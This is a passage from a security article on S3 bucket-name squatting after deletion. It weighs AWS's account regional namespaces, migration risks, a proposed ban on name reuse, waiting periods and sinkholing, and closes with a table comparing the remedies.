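Closing an account can also cause a leak, because CloudTrail's delivery settings, called trails, remain in place and could keep sending logs to a bucket that was deleted with the account. The leak would probably be small, since a closed account has little activity left to record, but deleting the trails before closing the account prevents it.

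### Names that only one account can create

In March 2026, AWS introduced names that stay with an account even after it closes. AWS calls the feature account regional namespaces, and its example of such a name is:

`mybucket-123456789012-us-east-1-an`

The customer chooses only the first part, `mybucket`. The account number follows, then the region (Northern Virginia), then `an`, which Ian Mckay takes to stand for "account namespace". In this region, the ending takes 26 characters, including hyphens. S3 still limits the whole name to 63 characters, which leaves 37 for the customer's part.

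If another account tries to create this bucket, S3 rejects the request because the account number in the name doesn't match the requester's. This happens whether the bucket exists, has never existed or has been deleted. CDK's staging buckets also had account numbers in their names, but at that time any account could create a bucket with another account's number in its name, so the number only made the name easier to guess. Now that S3 checks the number, a stranger who guesses the name still can't create the bucket.

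AWS never reuses the number of a closed account, so after a bankruptcy nobody can re-create a bucket whose name is tied to that number. Every remaining reference to the bucket fails permanently. If Fernhill had published its installer in such a bucket, its customers would have been safe from re-registration even if nobody kept the account open.

Akai (2026) explains in *Amazon S3 now supports account regional namespaces* that account regional bucket names are still part of the global namespace, where AWS has reserved a section for each account. When Akai tried to create an ordinary bucket whose name had the new kind of ending, S3 rejected the request. He suspects that this restriction is new. If so, a few older buckets may already have names of this form, which could conflict with names that AWS has now reserved for other accounts.

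The new names don't tell people who owns a bucket. A stranger can create a bucket called `fernhill` followed by their own account number, and few customers would know which number is Fernhill's. The feature protects an address that was correct when someone wrote it down, but it doesn't help a customer who copies a wrong address from a forum.

### Why old names remain exposed

Customers have to choose the new kind of name, because S3 still creates buckets in the shared pool by default. AWS recommends the new kind, which costs nothing extra and supports the same features. It protects only those new buckets whose owners choose it, although heise online's *AWS S3* reports that the feature completely prevents squatting for new buckets. An old deployment script that creates buckets in the shared pool will keep doing so.

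A company can use a policy to stop its staff from creating new buckets in the shared pool of names. AWS suggests applying the policy first to new and experimental accounts and last to live systems, because enforcing it too early would disrupt teams that still create buckets in the shared pool.

None of this affects names that customers deleted before March 2026. Mckay writes on One Cloud Please that the change also doesn't protect existing buckets or templates that people have already published. He calls bucket squatting dead in his headline, but later corrects this to "dying, not dead". Even that is optimistic for deleted names, because every address in watchTowr's study was of the old kind and AWS can't change the copies in other people's software.

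### Moving to a new name

S3 can't rename a bucket, so an owner who wants the new protection for existing files has to create a second bucket and move them. In its migration guide, AWS recommends copying the files, updating every reference, and monitoring the old bucket until requests stop, and suggests a further grace period of 14 days.

If the owner then deletes the old bucket, its name goes back into the shared pool. Any reference the owner missed, which was harmless before the migration, becomes a dangling reference. Fernhill could update its own website in an afternoon, but not the reseller's guide or the disk image at a customer's office. The migration would have given a stranger the chance to take over Fernhill's downloads, even though it was meant to improve security.

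In its migration guide, AWS lists safely retiring old buckets as one reason to migrate, but later says the safest approach is to keep the old bucket indefinitely, even if it is empty. It recommends that most customers use the new names for new buckets and leave existing ones alone.

The 14-day period is a weak test of whether anyone still needs a bucket. A program that makes one request every 30 days has about a 53% chance of making none in a given 14-day period, and one that makes a request every 90 days has an 84% chance. An office that installs Fernhill's software only when it buys new computers might not make a request all year. Monitoring can also make an unused bucket look needed, because people who scan for open buckets may keep requesting files from a well-known name long after the real software has stopped using it.

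Migration is more useful for data streams. If a company sends its backups or logs to a bucket with the new kind of name, an intruder who deletes that bucket can't re-create it in an outside account. This restriction would have stopped Unit 42's tests on S3 replication and Data Firehose, even though neither service checks who owns the bucket.

### The dispute over reusing names

Harris wants AWS to stop customers from registering any name that somebody has used before. He told TechTarget that this "would entirely kill this vulnerability class" on S3, and that watchTowr had repeatedly suggested it to AWS. He argues that a published reference lasts forever, so nobody should ever be able to register the name again. He admitted to The Record that there could be objections, such as customers needing to transfer buckets between accounts, and said he would defer to AWS on the reasons for its current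 policy. But he doubted that those needs outweighed the harm his team had shown to be possible.

Frieß and colleagues reached a similar view from their study of hijacked websites. They recommend that cloud providers refuse to re-register recently released names, or keep the names that customers choose out of public addresses. Their first proposal is milder than Harris's because it covers only recently released names. It would work against the attackers they studied, who could easily move on to another company's domain.

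AWS denied that S3 was at fault but recommended using the ownership check, putting unique identifiers in bucket names, and configuring applications to use only buckets the customer owns. In its statement to TechTarget, AWS didn't explain why it allows deleted bucket names to be reused.

AWS's advice works for a company's internal systems, but it doesn't answer Harris, who is mostly talking about files that one organisation publishes for others. A long random identifier stops two customers from choosing the same name by accident and stops a stranger from guessing it, but once the full name is in a public script, the stranger can copy it. A customer who downloads an antivirus update can't restrict the software to buckets they own, because the bucket belongs to the antivirus company.

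AWS has a good point about responsibility, since the owners deleted those buckets despite a documented warning and could have kept them for almost nothing. But the people at risk are the owners' customers, who had no say in the decision to delete them.

### What a ban would cost

Some customers need to reuse a bucket name, for example to move a bucket to another region or to run nightly tests that create and delete the same bucket. A rule that banned only other accounts from reusing the name would allow both.

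That exemption wouldn't help everyone. The customer who wrote *Cannot re-create S3 bucket present in a deleted account* needed the old name for a replacement account, because their deployment tool built bucket names from the company's domain and the account's name. AWS treated the old and new accounts as different customers, so even a ban that exempted former owners would have blocked this customer permanently. They could have changed their naming scheme, but didn't want to. AWS could handle such cases by hand, but it would have to verify that the person asking was the former owner. watchTowr had the same difficulty when it tried to return its buckets.

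A ban on reusing deleted names would also gradually use up the available names. This hardly matters for long names, which are practically unlimited, but fewer than 50,000 three-character names are possible. A vandal could worsen the shortage of short names by creating buckets with attractive names and deleting them immediately, so that nobody else could use those names. At present, a squatter has to keep a name to block others from using it.

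These drawbacks look manageable. AWS already accepts permanent locking for its new names, since nobody will ever be able to use the endings that belong to closed accounts. Unlike locking names in the shared pool, this doesn't take away names that other customers might want, but it shows that AWS doesn't object to permanent locking in principle.

A ban on reusing bucket names is harder to apply to names that customers have already deleted. A ban that began tomorrow would protect Fernhill only if AWS still had a record that the name was once used, and AWS hasn't disclosed how complete its records are. If a stranger has already re-registered a name, the ban would even protect the stranger's control of it.

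### A ban, a waiting period or a blocklist

A waiting period restricts customers less than a ban, because every name eventually becomes available again. It works best for software that someone monitors. If Fernhill's help agent fails for two weeks, customers will complain, and an engineer can re-create the bucket before anyone else is allowed to. A waiting period would also stop an intruder from deleting a bucket and immediately redirecting its data stream. Azure's limits on reuse may be why Frieß and colleagues found no hijacks of its blob storage.

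A waiting period before a deleted bucket name can be reused would have to be long to protect abandoned software. The bignum attacker registered the bucket within a little over five months of its deletion, so a one-year wait would have prevented that attack, but a two-week wait would not. Some of the buckets that watchTowr registered had apparently been abandoned for years, and a waiting period long enough to cover them would effectively ban reuse.

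Sinkholing stops anyone from registering specific names, as AWS did with watchTowr's buckets. It is the only one of the three that AWS has used on old names in the shared pool, and customers can still reuse other names. But somebody has to find each dangerous name before an attacker does, and so far researchers have found them a few dozen or a few hundred at a time. AWS is better placed to find them because it can see which missing buckets still receive requests. It would have to distinguish real software from scanners, perhaps by looking for repeated requests for one specific file.

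AWS could both permanently reserve each newly deleted name for the account that last held it and block names deleted earlier that software still requests. This would protect far more people than waiting for each customer to adopt the new naming scheme, but it would create some extra work for AWS's support staff.

### Which remedy helps in which case

A remedy counts as working in the table if it keeps a stranger's bucket from supplying files or receiving data. Digests and signatures protect downloads no matter who owns the bucket, so the table omits them.

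| Remedy | Old anonymous download | Signed request | Data stream | Agent's memory store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected-owner condition | No help | Works if the program sends the account number | Works only if the service checks ownership | Works if the agent's software can send the number |
| Organisation-wide policy | No help | Works for the organisation's own accounts | Works if the stream uses the customer's role | Works if the agent uses the organisation's credentials |
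| Keeping the old bucket private | Works while the account stays open | Works while the account stays open | Works while the account stays open | Works while the account stays open |
| Account regional name | No help for existing addresses | Works once the program uses the new name | Works once the stream uses the new name | Works once the agent uses the new name |
| Permanent ban on reuse by other accounts | Works if it includes names already deleted | Works | Works | Works |
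| Waiting period | Little help after several years | Gives the owner time to notice errors | Stops an immediate swap | Helps if somebody notices that the agent has failed |
| Sinkholing | Works for names that somebody finds | Works for names that somebody finds | Unlikely to help, since few of these names are public | Unlikely to help unless the name is public |
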